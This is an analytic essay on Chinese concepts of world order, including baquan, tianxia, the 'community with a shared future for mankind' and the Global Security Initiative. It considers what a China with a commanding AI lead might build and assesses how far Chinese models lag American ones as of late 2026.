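# Chinese concepts of world order and the prospect of an AI-dominant China

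## What does it mean to apply Chinese ideas of world order to AI?

A world order is the set of rules, institutions and power relations through which states deal with one another. The United States has led the most influential one since 1945, and much Western writing concerns how long that will last. Chinese leaders and scholars have proposed other arrangements. The leadership officially calls the order it wants a "community with a shared future for mankind". In April 2022 it added the Global Security Initiative, a proposal for an international security order. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang and several rival scholars have revived tianxia, "all under heaven", the classical Chinese term for the whole world as one political and moral realm.

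None of these ideas was originally about artificial intelligence. Applying them to AI means asking what China's leaders would build if the country gained a commanding lead in the technology, and how they could use these ideas to justify leading other states. Nobody has produced an official Chinese plan for AI hegemony, so any answer rests on texts written for other purposes. It also depends on what those texts mean, who endorses them and how large the lead in AI would have to be.

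### Hegemony and baquan

Chinese leaders have promised for decades that their country will never seek hegemony. Xi Jinping has said that pursuing it is "not in China's DNA", according to World Politics Review's *Hegemony Might Not Be All It's Cracked Up to Be*. But in 2016 Harry Harris, then head of the US Pacific Command, told a Senate committee that China seeks hegemony in East Asia. *What Is Hegemony?* (McKinney, 2018) compares such statements and points out that the speakers may mean different things by "hegemony".

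The English word "hegemony" has two meanings. The historian George Grote, who brought it into modern use in 1849, took it to mean legitimate leadership among the Greek cities, as opposed to the domination that Athens came to exercise. For the political scientist John Mearsheimer, a hegemon is a state so strong that no other can seriously threaten it, whether or not the others like it. Many international relations scholars combine consent and force. In *The long game*, a study of Chinese strategy towards the United States, Doshi (2021) broke a hegemon's position into three "forms of control": the capacity to coerce other states, inducements that make it worth their while to comply, and legitimacy, which lets the hegemon command by right. In this wider sense, hegemony is one state's leadership of others through superior power and some degree of consent. The term is descriptive, and some scholars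 have applied it to the United States with approval.

Nobody uses baquan, the Chinese word for hegemony, approvingly. In *Hegemony in Chinese?*, Nordin (2014) traced its root, ba, through official and academic writing and found that it means immoral leadership as well as leadership. The same character appears in the words for seizing something by force (baju), aggressiveness (baqi) and despotic conduct (bashu). An article in Small Wars Journal makes the compatible point that when the Communist Party accuses a state of hegemony, the charge depends on the type of power the state has, not the amount.

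This changes the meaning of the Chinese government's pledge, in a 2005 white paper, not to seek hegemony "in the future when it gets stronger". Linsay Cunningham-Cross and William Callahan, whom Nordin quotes, thought the pledge was close to empty because the Chinese state "is merely saying that it will never see itself as immoral", and few states see themselves that way.

This goes a little too far, because a promise not to coerce others has some content and outsiders can check it against conduct. McKinney's account is better: Chinese leaders reject hegemony as empire but, under Xi, increasingly embrace it as international leadership. For example, an official explaining the 2022 revision of the party charter in China Daily said that the changes would help in "leading the tide of human progress". The Center for Strategic Translation, which keeps a critical glossary of party terms, says that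 Chinese leaders want an order without hegemons in which China is the hub of trade and has a central role in global institutions. That is the Center's reading, and no official would put it that way, but it is consistent if "hegemon" means a state that relies on coercion. Some Chinese scholars explicitly distinguish humane authority (wangdao) from rule by force (badao).

In practice, the line between leading and dominating is hard to draw. The historian Paul Schroeder compared the difference between hegemony and empire to that between warm, hot and boiling water. McKinney applied this scale to China and rated the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development lender that China launched, about as warm as American institution-building after 1945. McKinney rated Chinese behaviour in the South China Sea as hotter, meaning closer to empire.

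### Who speaks for China

In December 2016 The Guardian reported that "state media" had said China should plan to take Taiwan by force. Its source was an editorial in the Global Times, a commercial tabloid that belongs to the People's Daily group but does not speak for it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) uses the case to introduce a rule from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that a statement's authority depends on the rank of whoever issues it.

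Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, worked the rule out in detail for a narrow purpose, which was to read Chinese warnings before a possible use of force. Nobody designed it for essays on world order. Extended to them, it gives roughly this ranking, from the most authoritative down:

1. The state constitution and the party charter. The national legislature amended the constitution in March 2018 so that its statement of foreign policy now "promotes the building of a community with a shared future for humanity", in the English text that China Daily published as *Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018). A party congress unanimously adopted the current charter in October 2022, as Xinhua's *Full text of resolution on Party Constitution amendment* (2022) records.
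2. Leaders' speeches. The party's general secretary outranks the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, who outrank ordinary Politburo members and ministers, who outrank provincial chiefs. Godwin and Miller advise more caution with remarks that only foreign media report, because Chinese officials have not vetted the wording.
3. White papers and ministry papers. These give the government's agreed position at some length. Among shorter items, a statement in the name of the whole government stands above one from the Foreign Ministry, and a ministry statement stands above a spokesperson's answer at a press conference.
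4. Scholars at state institutions, such as Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Some have the ear of officials. Their signed work still commits nobody else.
5. Independent thinkers, who answer only for themselves.

The place of publication can mislead readers about how much authority a text carries. An unsigned editorial in People's Daily carries the authority of the party's Central Committee, but a signed article in the same issue does not. Articles under pen names fall between the two. One such name is "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China" and is probably used by the paper's international staff. Specialists have disagreed about how much weight pen-name articles deserve.

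A more awkward problem is that the most authoritative texts are the least specific. The clause in the constitution is a dozen words long and defines nothing. A reader who wants more detail has to turn to progressively less authoritative texts. Doshi, who built a database of party documents to study Chinese strategy, found no master text. He pieced together an outline from many documents, giving most weight to the formulas the party uses to record internal agreement: the "line", then the "guideline", then the "policy".

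Readers who ignore a text's rank can misuse Zhao Tingyang's *All Under Heaven*, published in English in 2021. *Reconceptualizing International Order* (Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller 2024), a review of four Chinese theories, identifies Zhao's ideal as a legitimate supranational authority, one that stands above states. An analyst who quoted this as Beijing's plan for the world would be attributing to the Chinese government an aim that the constitution, its highest legal text, gives reason to doubt. The constitution has the shared-future clause in the same passage as the "five principles" of Chinese diplomacy, which include mutual respect for sovereignty and noninterference in each other's internal affairs. An authority above states fits badly with both of these principles.

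Zhao does not speak for Chinese scholars either. The historian Xu Jilin has a rival version of tianxia, and the other three authors in the review each want something else: a moral hierarchy under a leading state, a continuous process of managing relationships, or cooperation among states with different functions. Xiong and colleagues could not link any of the four theories to particular policies, though they thought it plausible that China's foreign policy elite knows the ideas. A book like Zhao's is therefore fair evidence of the arguments available to Chinese officials, but it doesn't reliably show which ones they have adopted.

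### How far off an AI-dominant China is

China is AI-dominant, as the term is used here, if its lead in AI is so large that other states depend on its systems or cannot match its power. These two conditions differ much as the two meanings of hegemony do. Governments might come to depend on Chinese models after freely choosing them because they are cheap and good, but no government chooses to be outmatched. The definition does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, though a country that was the only one with AGI might well satisfy it.

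China is nowhere near this in December 2026, because it is still behind. The most recent measurement is by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) covers the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and records how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

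The 93-day figure needs some care because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and measured to that date the lag was 52 days. For a couple of weeks that autumn, Kimi's score of 55 on another index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis put it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google.

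Other estimates are less favorable to China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are not available online. This suggests that public scores may make open models look better than they are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, and Chinese models have improved quickly since he made that estimate.

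All these comparisons are imperfect. Most compare open models with closed ones, which is only a proxy for comparing China with the United States. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Still, the estimates all show the same side ahead by months.

For the hypothetical to come true, China would have to close that gap and then open a far larger lead of its own. A three-month lead would not be enough, just as the present American lead has not put China at America's mercy. It is also unclear whether Chinese leaders are seeking the kind of breakthrough that could create a large enough lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. These measurements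 don't show when the scenario might happen, and I would not put a date on it.

### From texts to a Chinese-led order

Using a Chinese text about world order to forecast what an AI-dominant China would do requires three inferences. Scholars dispute all three, and a reader can accept one and reject the next.

One inference is from words to intentions. Doshi divides the field into "believers", who think China has a strategy to displace the United States, and "skeptics", who do not. Wang Jisi of Peking University, a skeptic, has said that no one could devise a strategy that would cover all of China's national interests. Doshi is a believer, but in addition to texts he requires evidence of institutions capable of carrying out a strategy and of conduct that fits it.

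Another inference is from China's present intentions to its conduct once it is much more powerful. The 2005 white paper makes a promise about how China would act then, but the people who made it governed a much weaker country. Godwin and Miller thought that China's reluctance to confront the American military might fade as its own forces improved. Doshi argues that Chinese strategy has shifted whenever leaders changed their estimate of American power, notably after the 2008 financial crisis and after 2016. Some scholars in the debate that Xiong and colleagues survey instead expect China to keep supporting an order under which it grew rich, but neither side has been able to observe a China more powerful than every other country.

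The last step is from a lead in AI to power on that scale. CNAS argues that even AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, but it also advises Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

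## What is the "community with a shared future for mankind"?

The "community with a shared future for mankind" (renlei mingyun gongtongti, literally "mankind's community of common destiny") is the Chinese leadership's name for the world order it wants. The phrase is a tifa, a set formulation that signals the party line. Xi Jinping had used it in public more than a hundred times by early 2018, according to *Beijing's Vision for a Reshaped International Order* (Rolland 2018). Later that year Yang Jiechi, the Politburo member then responsible for foreign policy, called building this community "the overall goal of China's foreign affairs work" (quoted by the Center for Strategic Translation).

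### From Taiwan to the constitution

The phrase entered party language as a description of the mainland's relationship with Taiwan. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, told the party congress of 2007 that the people of the mainland and of Taiwan were a mingyun gongtongti joined by blood. English readers could easily miss the phrase, because the official translation renders it only as "share a common destiny" (bilingual text in China Daily, *十七大报告全文英汉对照*, 2007).

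Five years later, Hu used the term twice in one report. *Full text of Hu's report at 18th Party Congress* (Hu, 2012) again applied it to Taiwan, now translated as "community of common destiny". The foreign policy chapter, which China Daily (2012) published in Chinese and English, extended it to all of mankind. Hu wanted to "raise awareness" that human beings share such a community, and concluded that a country pursuing its own interests should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others. In the same chapter, he promised that China would not interfere in other countries' affairs and would never seek hegemony.

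The official history starts a few months later. A government white paper of September 2023, which "The World and Japan" Database (2023) reproduces, credits Xi with first raising the vision in Moscow in March 2013. Hu's report shows that this is wrong, at least about the wording. Xi's claim in Moscow was also fairly modest. In *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Peace and Development*, Xi (2013) observed that countries depended on one another more than ever and that mankind had "increasingly emerged as a community of common destiny". He was describing the world as it already was, without calling on anyone to build such a community.

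The phrase became a programme over the next few years. In October 2013 Xi told a conference on relations with China's neighbours that awareness of a common destiny should "take root" in those countries. In March 2015 he used the phrase in the title of a speech at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, *Towards a Community of Common Destiny and A New Future for Asia* (Xi, 2015). On 28 September 2015 he used it at the United Nations in New York, where the official English changed from "destiny" to "shared future". In *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, a history of the phrase for the China Media Project, Stella Chan explains the change as an attempt to calm foreign audiences, some of whom heard inevitability and expansion in "destiny". The Chinese words stayed the same, and Chan thinks "future" translates them poorly.

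Xi set the idea out at greater length at the UN in Geneva in January 2017. Liza Tobin recounts in *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance* that a party congress that October wrote the idea into the party charter, along with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. A clause on the shared future entered the preamble of the state constitution in March 2018. *China's concept of a shared future* (Mahoney, 2023) quotes the full passage, in which the sentence after the clause opposes imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism. The clause commits the state to promoting the "building" of the community, but it creates no institution to do so and gives other countries no rights or duties.

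### What the vision asks for

Most of the content is much older than the phrase. The "five principles" of Chinese diplomacy, which Premier Zhou Enlai proposed to India in 1954, already included equality, non-aggression and non-interference. Hu's slogan was a "harmonious world", which the Center for Strategic Translation traces to a 2003 speech and Tobin to one in 2005. It covered politics, security, economic development, culture and the environment, and Xi kept all five fields.

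In politics, all states should count as equals, whatever their size or system of government. Chinese leaders call this "democracy in international relations", though it doesn't involve elections. A one-party state and a parliamentary one would have the same standing, and neither could tell the other how to govern itself. Xi made this point in Moscow by saying that only the wearer knows if the shoes fit.

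On security, Xi called at Geneva for partnerships based on "dialogue, non-confrontation, and non-alliance". Unlike an ally, such a partner has no treaty duty to help defend you, so it can be friendly with your enemies. Xi counted 90 such partnerships in 2017. China has avoided new alliances fairly consistently. Its last new mutual defence pact was with North Korea in 1961, according to Chatham House (2025). In this vision, the parties to a war should talk, with the UN mediating if necessary. Tobin gives the example of Syria, where China insisted that a political settlement was the only legitimate way out.

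Development comes first because Chinese leaders regard poverty as a root cause of terrorism and refugee crises. The ordering also affects human rights. Chan finds that the concept turns questions about individual rights into questions about peace, development and sovereignty. *The Future of Common Destiny* (Bandurski, 2019) likewise argues that it again puts the rights of nations above those of individuals. The demands in the last two fields are less contentious. Xi said at Geneva that no civilization is superior or inferior to another, and he endorsed the UN's goals for sustainable development.

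### How the four initiatives divide the work

Between 2021 and 2025, Xi announced four "global initiatives" meant to put the vision into practice. *How does China view the future of world order?*, by Cheung, Arho Havrén and Jones, gives dates for the first three. The newest official account of how all four fit together is *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper of 17 June 2026 from China's State Council Information Office. It assigns each initiative its own problem and intended result.

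| Initiative | Year | Problem it is meant to answer | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Development Initiative | 2021 | Delays in meeting the UN's 2030 development goals, and a widening gap between rich and poor countries | Prosperity |
| Global Security Initiative | 2022 | States that seek absolute security at the expense of others | Stability |
| Global Civilization Initiative | 2023 | Talk of a "clash of civilizations" and of rival political systems | Mutual trust |
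| Global Governance Initiative | 2025 | Efforts to undermine the UN, and gaps in international rules | Justice |

The development initiative has the most money and projects. The white paper lists a $4 billion fund, more than 1,800 projects and 80,000 people trained. The civilization initiative works mainly through conferences and exchanges, though China also got the UN General Assembly to unanimously adopt a resolution creating an annual day for dialogue among civilizations.

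The governance initiative is about international institutions. Its five "core concepts" are sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real actions. These are too general to dispute, but the paper also makes specific requests. It calls for the International Monetary Fund to realign its quotas, which determine most of each member's voting power, and for the World Bank to review its shareholdings. It also calls for more developing countries on the UN Security Council, with priority for Africa, and for new rules in fields that have few, including outer space, cyberspace and artificial intelligence.

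According to the paper, nearly 160 countries and international organizations support the governance initiative, but only a little over 60 countries have joined the group of friends that promotes it. Membership in the group is probably the better measure of support, because praising the initiative in a joint statement commits a government to very little.

### Who decides when states disagree

Xi said in Moscow that the governments and peoples of all countries should settle world affairs "through consultation", and the 2026 white paper repeats this many times. Neither text explains what happens if consultation fails. The paper recommends "seeking common ground while shelving differences", which is sensible advice when a dispute can wait, but wars and disputed borders are often too urgent for that.

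China's position on Ukraine shows the difficulty. The paper lists four principles that guide it, including that the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all countries should be upheld and that the "legitimate security concerns of all parties" should be taken seriously. Russia says its security required the invasion and Ukraine says the invasion violated its sovereignty, so each can cite a principle. The list doesn't rank the principles or name anyone to judge which concerns are legitimate.

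The UN is the nearest thing to an arbiter in these texts. The white paper calls for the Security Council to keep its primary role in peace and security, and China is one of the five permanent members that can veto the council's decisions. That veto is hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, which the same paper calls the supreme norm between states. Its passage on reforming the council proposes wider representation but does not mention the veto.

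China has also led the creation of a new body for settling disputes, the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in October 2025. Thirty-three countries signed its founding convention. A mediator can suggest a settlement but cannot impose one, so the parties decide whether to accept it.

The existing order has most of this gap too. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. China also defends at least one system of binding judgments. In the white paper, it complains that "a certain major power", plainly the United States, has paralysed dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization.

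The gap matters even more in a proposal that rejects alliances. If no procedure settles a dispute, bargaining strength usually will, and a weak state without allies has little of it. Suppose a government ran its hospitals and ministries on Chinese AI systems and then fell out with Beijing. The two sides could consult as sovereign equals, as the texts require, but both would know that China could withdraw the systems. The texts contain no rule that would prevent this outcome, though they also give no indication that China wants it.

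### The quarrel over six words at the UN

In June 2020 the UN's members had to agree on a declaration for the organization's 75th anniversary. Because of the pandemic they used a "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline. The draft promised stronger cooperation "for the common good of present and future generations". According to IISD, an institute that reports on UN negotiations, the final version added "and to realize our shared vision for a common future".

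Britain objected, also on behalf of Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States. Their letter did not mention China. Indian officials told The Wire, an Indian news site, that the phrase was a deliberate reference to Xi's concept and that a UN document should contain no political ideology. They also complained that the phrase had first appeared in the final draft of 17 June, just as the silence period began, so nobody could negotiate over it. The six countries proposed "a better future as envisaged in the preamble of the UN Charter" instead.

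China objected to the removal, with support from Russia, Pakistan and Syria. It pointed out that the same phrase had been in the June 2019 resolution that planned the anniversary. UNA-UK, a British association that campaigns for the UN, sided with China on this point in its *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*. It argued that the wording went back to the 1987 Brundtland report on sustainable development and that Theresa May had used it as British prime minister. The president of the General Assembly then proposed "the common future of present and coming generations", and nobody objected.

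UNA-UK has the stronger argument about these particular words. "Shared vision for a common future" is not the Chinese slogan, and a diplomat could easily write it without thinking of Xi. But the objectors were right about the wider practice. Chatham House describes persistent Chinese efforts to place favoured slogans in joint statements and UN resolutions, and Indian officials said these sometimes succeed. On 22 June, the day before the six broke the silence, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a Chinese resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" by 23 votes to 16, with eight abstentions. India abstained, and its representative said that phrases like "community of shared future" had "not found universal acceptance".

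Governments dispute such phrases because Chinese writers later cite them as evidence of consent. *How can a community with a shared future for mankind* (Wang and Jiang, 2022), for example, mentions the concept's place in a UN resolution when arguing that it has international appeal. UNA-UK similarly contrasted the six objectors with the UN's other 187 members. But most of those 187 had said nothing, which under a silence procedure shows only that they could tolerate the text.

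### Reform or replacement?

Chinese officials present the vision as a way to repair the existing international system. According to the 2026 white paper, that system is imperfect but does not need to be dismantled or replaced. Some of China's conduct supports this account. Its share of the regular budget of the UN, an institution Beijing did not design, rose from under 1 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent in 2025.

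Josef Gregory Mahoney, a professor in Shanghai, goes further in the state magazine Beijing Review, arguing that the phrase can be understood as merely an acknowledgement that pandemics and climate change tie all countries together, and that foreigners who find an ideology in it are projecting their own. This reading fits Xi's Moscow speech quite well but not the constitution, because a state has no need to promote the building of something that already exists.

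Tobin, who had spent twelve years as a China specialist for the US government, reads the phrase as Beijing's plan to make the world compatible with its system of government and with Chinese leadership. If the plan succeeds, she expects a China-centred network of partnerships to replace American alliances, and foreigners to regard China's authoritarian model as superior to electoral democracy.

The wording of the texts supports much of this. Xi had earlier urged China to "actively participate" in reforming global governance, but in June 2018 he told it to "take an active part in leading" the reform. The 2026 paper also refers to China's leadership. Tobin's claim about partnerships is close to Xi's words on non-alliance. The texts do not state that China should be at the centre, but Chatham House's account of Chinese diplomacy suggests that it often is. China creates a grouping of states where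 no suitable one exists, and the United States belongs to none of the regional groupings through which China works.

Her claim about the superior model has less support in the texts. The white paper calls Chinese modernization "a new model for human progress", but in his Moscow speech Xi upheld the right of peoples to choose their own development paths. The official texts show only that China wants its model to be admired, not that it would require other countries to copy it.

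The Center for Strategic Translation's reading is harsher. It places China at the hub of trade and says that none of the new order's institutions will honour "human rights" or "universal values". The second claim goes too far as a summary of official wording. The white paper puts the UN at the centre, and its passage on human rights lists 29 treaties and six terms on the Human Rights Council as achievements. But the paper redefines the terms. It would protect rights through security and advance them through development, and it replaces universal values with "common values of humanity", which include democracy and freedom but don't specify what either requires of a government. A dissident could get little help from that list, so the Center may still be right about the effect.

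Bill Hayton, a British writer on China, sees the "community with a shared future" as an attack on the order that the victors of the Second World War set up after 1945. This is true of that order's human rights norms, but not of its institutions or its norm of sovereignty. In *China's Vision for World Order*, Kewalramani separates the order's institutions from its norms and finds that China largely preserves the institutions. The Chinese texts also support sovereignty, in a stricter form than many Western governments accept. They give much less support to the idea that outsiders may judge how a government treats its own people, which has been part of the UN's work since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948.

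China's language of reform is least convincing when applied to American alliances. Chatham House accepts that China's vision rests on traditional principles of sovereignty, but says the 2023 white paper can only be read as a wish for an alternative to the US-led order. Outdated UN bodies could be reformed through better representation, but a world of "non-alliance" would have no place for Washington's treaties with Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, which their members chose mostly out of fear of a stronger neighbour.

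## What order would the Global Security Initiative build?

As China describes it, the Global Security Initiative (GSI) would build a world of sovereign states without military blocs, in which governments settle disputes by talking and no state gains security at another's expense. Its results so far are more modest, mainly police training, conferences and many joint statements.

Xi Jinping announced the initiative at the Boao Forum on 21 April 2022, eight weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. China was then joining Russia in blaming the United States and NATO for the war (*China's Global Security Initiative*, 2024). Ten months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expanded the speech into six commitments and 20 priorities for cooperation in *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). The paper hardly criticises the United States, but the day before it appeared, the state news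 agency Xinhua released a report called "U.S. Hegemony and Its Perils". In *China's Global Security Initiative at Two*, the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel (2024) argues that China meant people to read the two together, with the Xinhua report as the diagnosis and the concept paper as the cure.

### Six commitments and twenty priorities

The ministry asks states to commit themselves to:

1. **"Common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security."** Xi introduced this formula in 2014. It means that every country's security counts, that threats go beyond armies, that states should pursue security through dialogue, and that development removes the causes of conflict.
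2. **Sovereignty and territorial integrity.** This includes non-interference and each country's right to choose its own social system.
3. **The UN Charter.** The ministry adds that "bloc confrontation" and hegemonism contradict the charter's spirit.
4. **The "legitimate security concerns of all countries".** The principle of indivisible security belongs here.
5. **Peaceful settlement of disputes through dialogue.** War and sanctions, in the ministry's view, are "no fundamental solution".
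6. **Security in both traditional and non-traditional fields.** The second group includes terrorism, climate change, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Fravel traces most of this to the five principles of 1954 and to the "new security concept" that Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, introduced in the mid-1990s.

The ministry also gives the commitments different weights. Respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity is "the basic premise", while taking security concerns seriously is only "an important principle". On that wording, Ukraine's borders ought to matter more than Russia's worries about NATO. But the ministry also calls the six commitments an "organic whole", and Beijing has not drawn this conclusion about Ukraine.

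The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper lists 20 priorities, ranging from peacekeeping and nuclear weapons to food supplies and drug trafficking. Several concern particular regions, including Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Africa and the Pacific islands. Europe has no entry of its own, and the war in Ukraine, the largest there since 1945, gets only a brief mention as one of several "hotspot issues". The paper includes almost no military cooperation apart from exchanges between academies. China's Foreign Ministry runs the initiative, rather than the army.

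Artificial intelligence comes under priority 15, together with "other emerging technologies". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants states to manage the security risks, and offers to help set up "an international mechanism with broad participation" and develop standards by consensus. On military uses, it mentions only that China has issued a position paper about regulating them. The ministry is much firmer in the next priority, on outer space, where it rejects weaponization and an arms race and supports a binding treaty, but it does neither for AI.

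### From Helsinki to Beijing

Indivisible security is a European idea. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe recognised that security in Europe was indivisible. This meant, roughly, that one half of the continent could not be safe while the other half felt threatened. The Act also recognised each state's right to join an alliance or stay out of one.

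The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe grew out of the Helsinki process. In a charter adopted at Istanbul in 1999, its members promised both that every state could freely choose its alliances and that no state would strengthen its security at the expense of others. These promises conflict when a country joins an alliance that its neighbour fears, and the charter did not specify which should take precedence.

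Russia based its case over Ukraine on the second promise. Early in 2022 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, wrote to Western governments that NATO's expansion had strengthened its members at Russia's expense. They replied that the agreement he was quoting also left Ukraine and others free to choose their allies. Russia then invaded Ukraine.

Fravel points out that China had used the phrase long before that April, when many took Xi's use of it to be a defence of Moscow. It had appeared in China's joint statements with Russia in the 2000s and 2010s and in communiqués of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security body. Mehta and Chadha (2022), in *China's Global Security Initiative Is a Bid to Dictate the Rules*, likewise thought it addressed Chinese concerns beyond the war. The timing surely helped Russia, but it does not explain why China wanted the principle.

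A likelier explanation is the network of American alliances around China. The Chinese version of the principle omits the right to choose an ally, which both European documents had protected. The concept paper defends a country's right to choose its "social systems and development paths" but does not mention alliances among those choices. In a white paper on national security (Foreign Languages Press, bilingual edition, 2025), the Chinese government goes further, opposing NATO's expansion, a NATO-like body in Asia, and "extended deterrence", the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons. Japan or South Korea could reasonably answer that giving up this protection would make them less secure.

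The Chinese version is also broader, because the ministry regards security as indivisible from development, and a state's security rights as indivisible from its obligations. An economic measure such as a trade restriction can therefore count as a breach of the principle, which is important for AI.

### Who decides which concerns are legitimate?

The concept paper protects only "legitimate and reasonable" security concerns. Like China's principles on Ukraine, it sets no test for which concerns qualify and gives nobody the job of deciding. The Security Council can't decide the matter if a permanent member uses its veto.

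This leaves each government to decide whether its own security concerns are legitimate. Fravel gives the example of territorial disputes, in which both claimants consider their own claim legitimate and each feels less secure because of the other's. He sees a contradiction, because the more firmly each state insists on its own legitimate concerns, the less common security there is.

China has invoked "indivisible security" selectively. Its 2023 position paper on Ukraine called for respect for legitimate interests but dropped the phrase itself. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, Fravel found that China's response did not mention any legitimate security concerns Israel might have. He concludes that China may often use the principle to put its own interests, or its partners', above those of other states. Two wars are a small sample, but they were the most prominent tests of the principle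 in its first two years.

*Security Without Institutions* (Romaniuk, 2026) reports a similar objection in New Delhi, where officials and analysts widely consider talk of indivisible security inconsistent with China's behaviour along the disputed Himalayan border and its close ties to Pakistan.

### Police, peace talks and joint statements

Police training is the GSI's most measurable product. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted nearly 900 training programmes that China gave to at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. In the GSI concept paper, China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. In September 2024 the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, told a police conference in Lianyungang that China had trained 2,700 foreign officers in the past year and would train 3,000 more in the next (Arab News). If his figures refer to the same kind of training,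 China was on course to meet its five-year pledge in about two years.

It is harder to show that the initiative caused any of this. *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026) documents at least 205 agreements between China's Ministry of Public Security and as many as 74 countries from 2006 to 2025. The busiest year was 2010, long before the GSI. Since the GSI's launch, the ministry has gained only five new bilateral partners (Burundi, Greece, Hungary, Mexico and Rwanda) and has signed further agreements with 13 existing ones. The topics of the agreements have not clearly changed either. The data are incomplete, as Chinese sources claimed more than 400 agreements in 2023, but they suggest that the initiative mostly renamed work already under way. An agreement also does not prove alignment with Beijing, since the United States is among the five countries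 that have signed the most.

Romaniuk counts the Chinese company Huawei's "Safe City" surveillance systems, which include facial recognition, among the GSI's practical mechanisms, and cites 73 agreements in 52 countries. But CSIS, a Washington think tank, published that count in 2019, so it can't show what the GSI has achieved since its launch in 2022. It does show how widely other governments had already accepted Chinese equipment in surveillance, a very sensitive area.

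China's best-known success in mediation is the March 2023 agreement that restored relations between Saudi Arabia and Iran. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, called it a successful effort to put the GSI into practice. Iraq had mediated between the two countries until the summer of 2022, and Saudi Arabia asked China to take over that December. Fravel considers China's role relatively minor. Tugendhat adds that the deal was never an explicit goal of the initiative, which was just a convenient label for it. China also brought rival Palestinian factions together for a declaration of unity and has mediated in northern Myanmar. It has issued several sets of principles on Ukraine and, with Brazil, a six-point proposal, but has not brought about a settlement.

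The white paper reported that 119 countries and international organizations had backed the GSI by the end of 2024, and CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, put the total at over 130 a year later. Chinese officials count expressions of "appreciation" as well as support, and as of 2024 they had published no full list. Fravel therefore checked the joint documents of 40 countries in the regional organizations that China was courting, and found that 17 had formally expressed support.

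Support for the Global Security Initiative (GSI) varied across Asia. Only five of the ten members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, had formally endorsed it. Indonesia would only "take note" of it, and the Philippines and Thailand agreed to "explore" cooperation, though all three were warmer towards China's development initiative. Nepal refused to support the GSI, citing its policy of non-alignment. In a 2023 survey of Southeast Asian opinion, 44 percent of respondents had little or no confidence that the GSI would benefit the region, while 27 percent were confident. China won the most support in groups it had set up itself, such as its summit with the five Central Asian states.

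These counts stop in May 2024, and support may well have grown since. The initiative's structure has changed little, and two years later Romaniuk still found no membership criteria, no permanent institutions and no duty of collective defence. Fravel thinks this vagueness is almost certainly deliberate, because an initiative with something for everybody attracts endorsements, and one without benchmarks can never fail. The obvious drawback for supporters is that praising the GSI gives them no claim on Chinese help.

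The order visible in practice consists mostly of separate relationships with Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, describes China's preferred arrangement as a hierarchical network of partnerships in place of treaty alliances. Chinese diplomats would reject the word "hierarchical", but China supplies the training, equipment and meeting places, which gives it more influence over each partner than the partner has over China.

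### Security at home and abroad

Some analysts think the GSI makes more sense as an extension of Chinese domestic policy. Since 2014 Xi has promoted a "comprehensive national security concept", which treats almost everything as a security matter, including culture, natural resources, data and overseas investments. William Matthews of Chatham House argued in a 2025 article for the Lowy Institute that the GSI very closely resembles this concept. He expects China to use the initiative to spread its understanding of security rather than its political system, especially where this helps other governments to protect Chinese investments.

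Beijing has since made the connection much more explicit. Its May 2025 white paper calls the GSI the "global element" of China's approach to national security. Jaramillo (2025) writes in *Recent Developments Underscore Beijing's Global Security Ambitions* that no earlier authoritative document had linked the two so clearly. This part of Matthews's argument therefore needs little inference.

He also argues, more harshly, that in practice some countries' security interests count as more legitimate than others'. His main evidence is the South China Sea, where China has built up land and intimidated other claimants. China justifies this by claiming sovereignty, while presenting its participation in regional talks as an example of the GSI at work. If dialogue is the only remedy and it fails, the stronger party keeps what it has taken.

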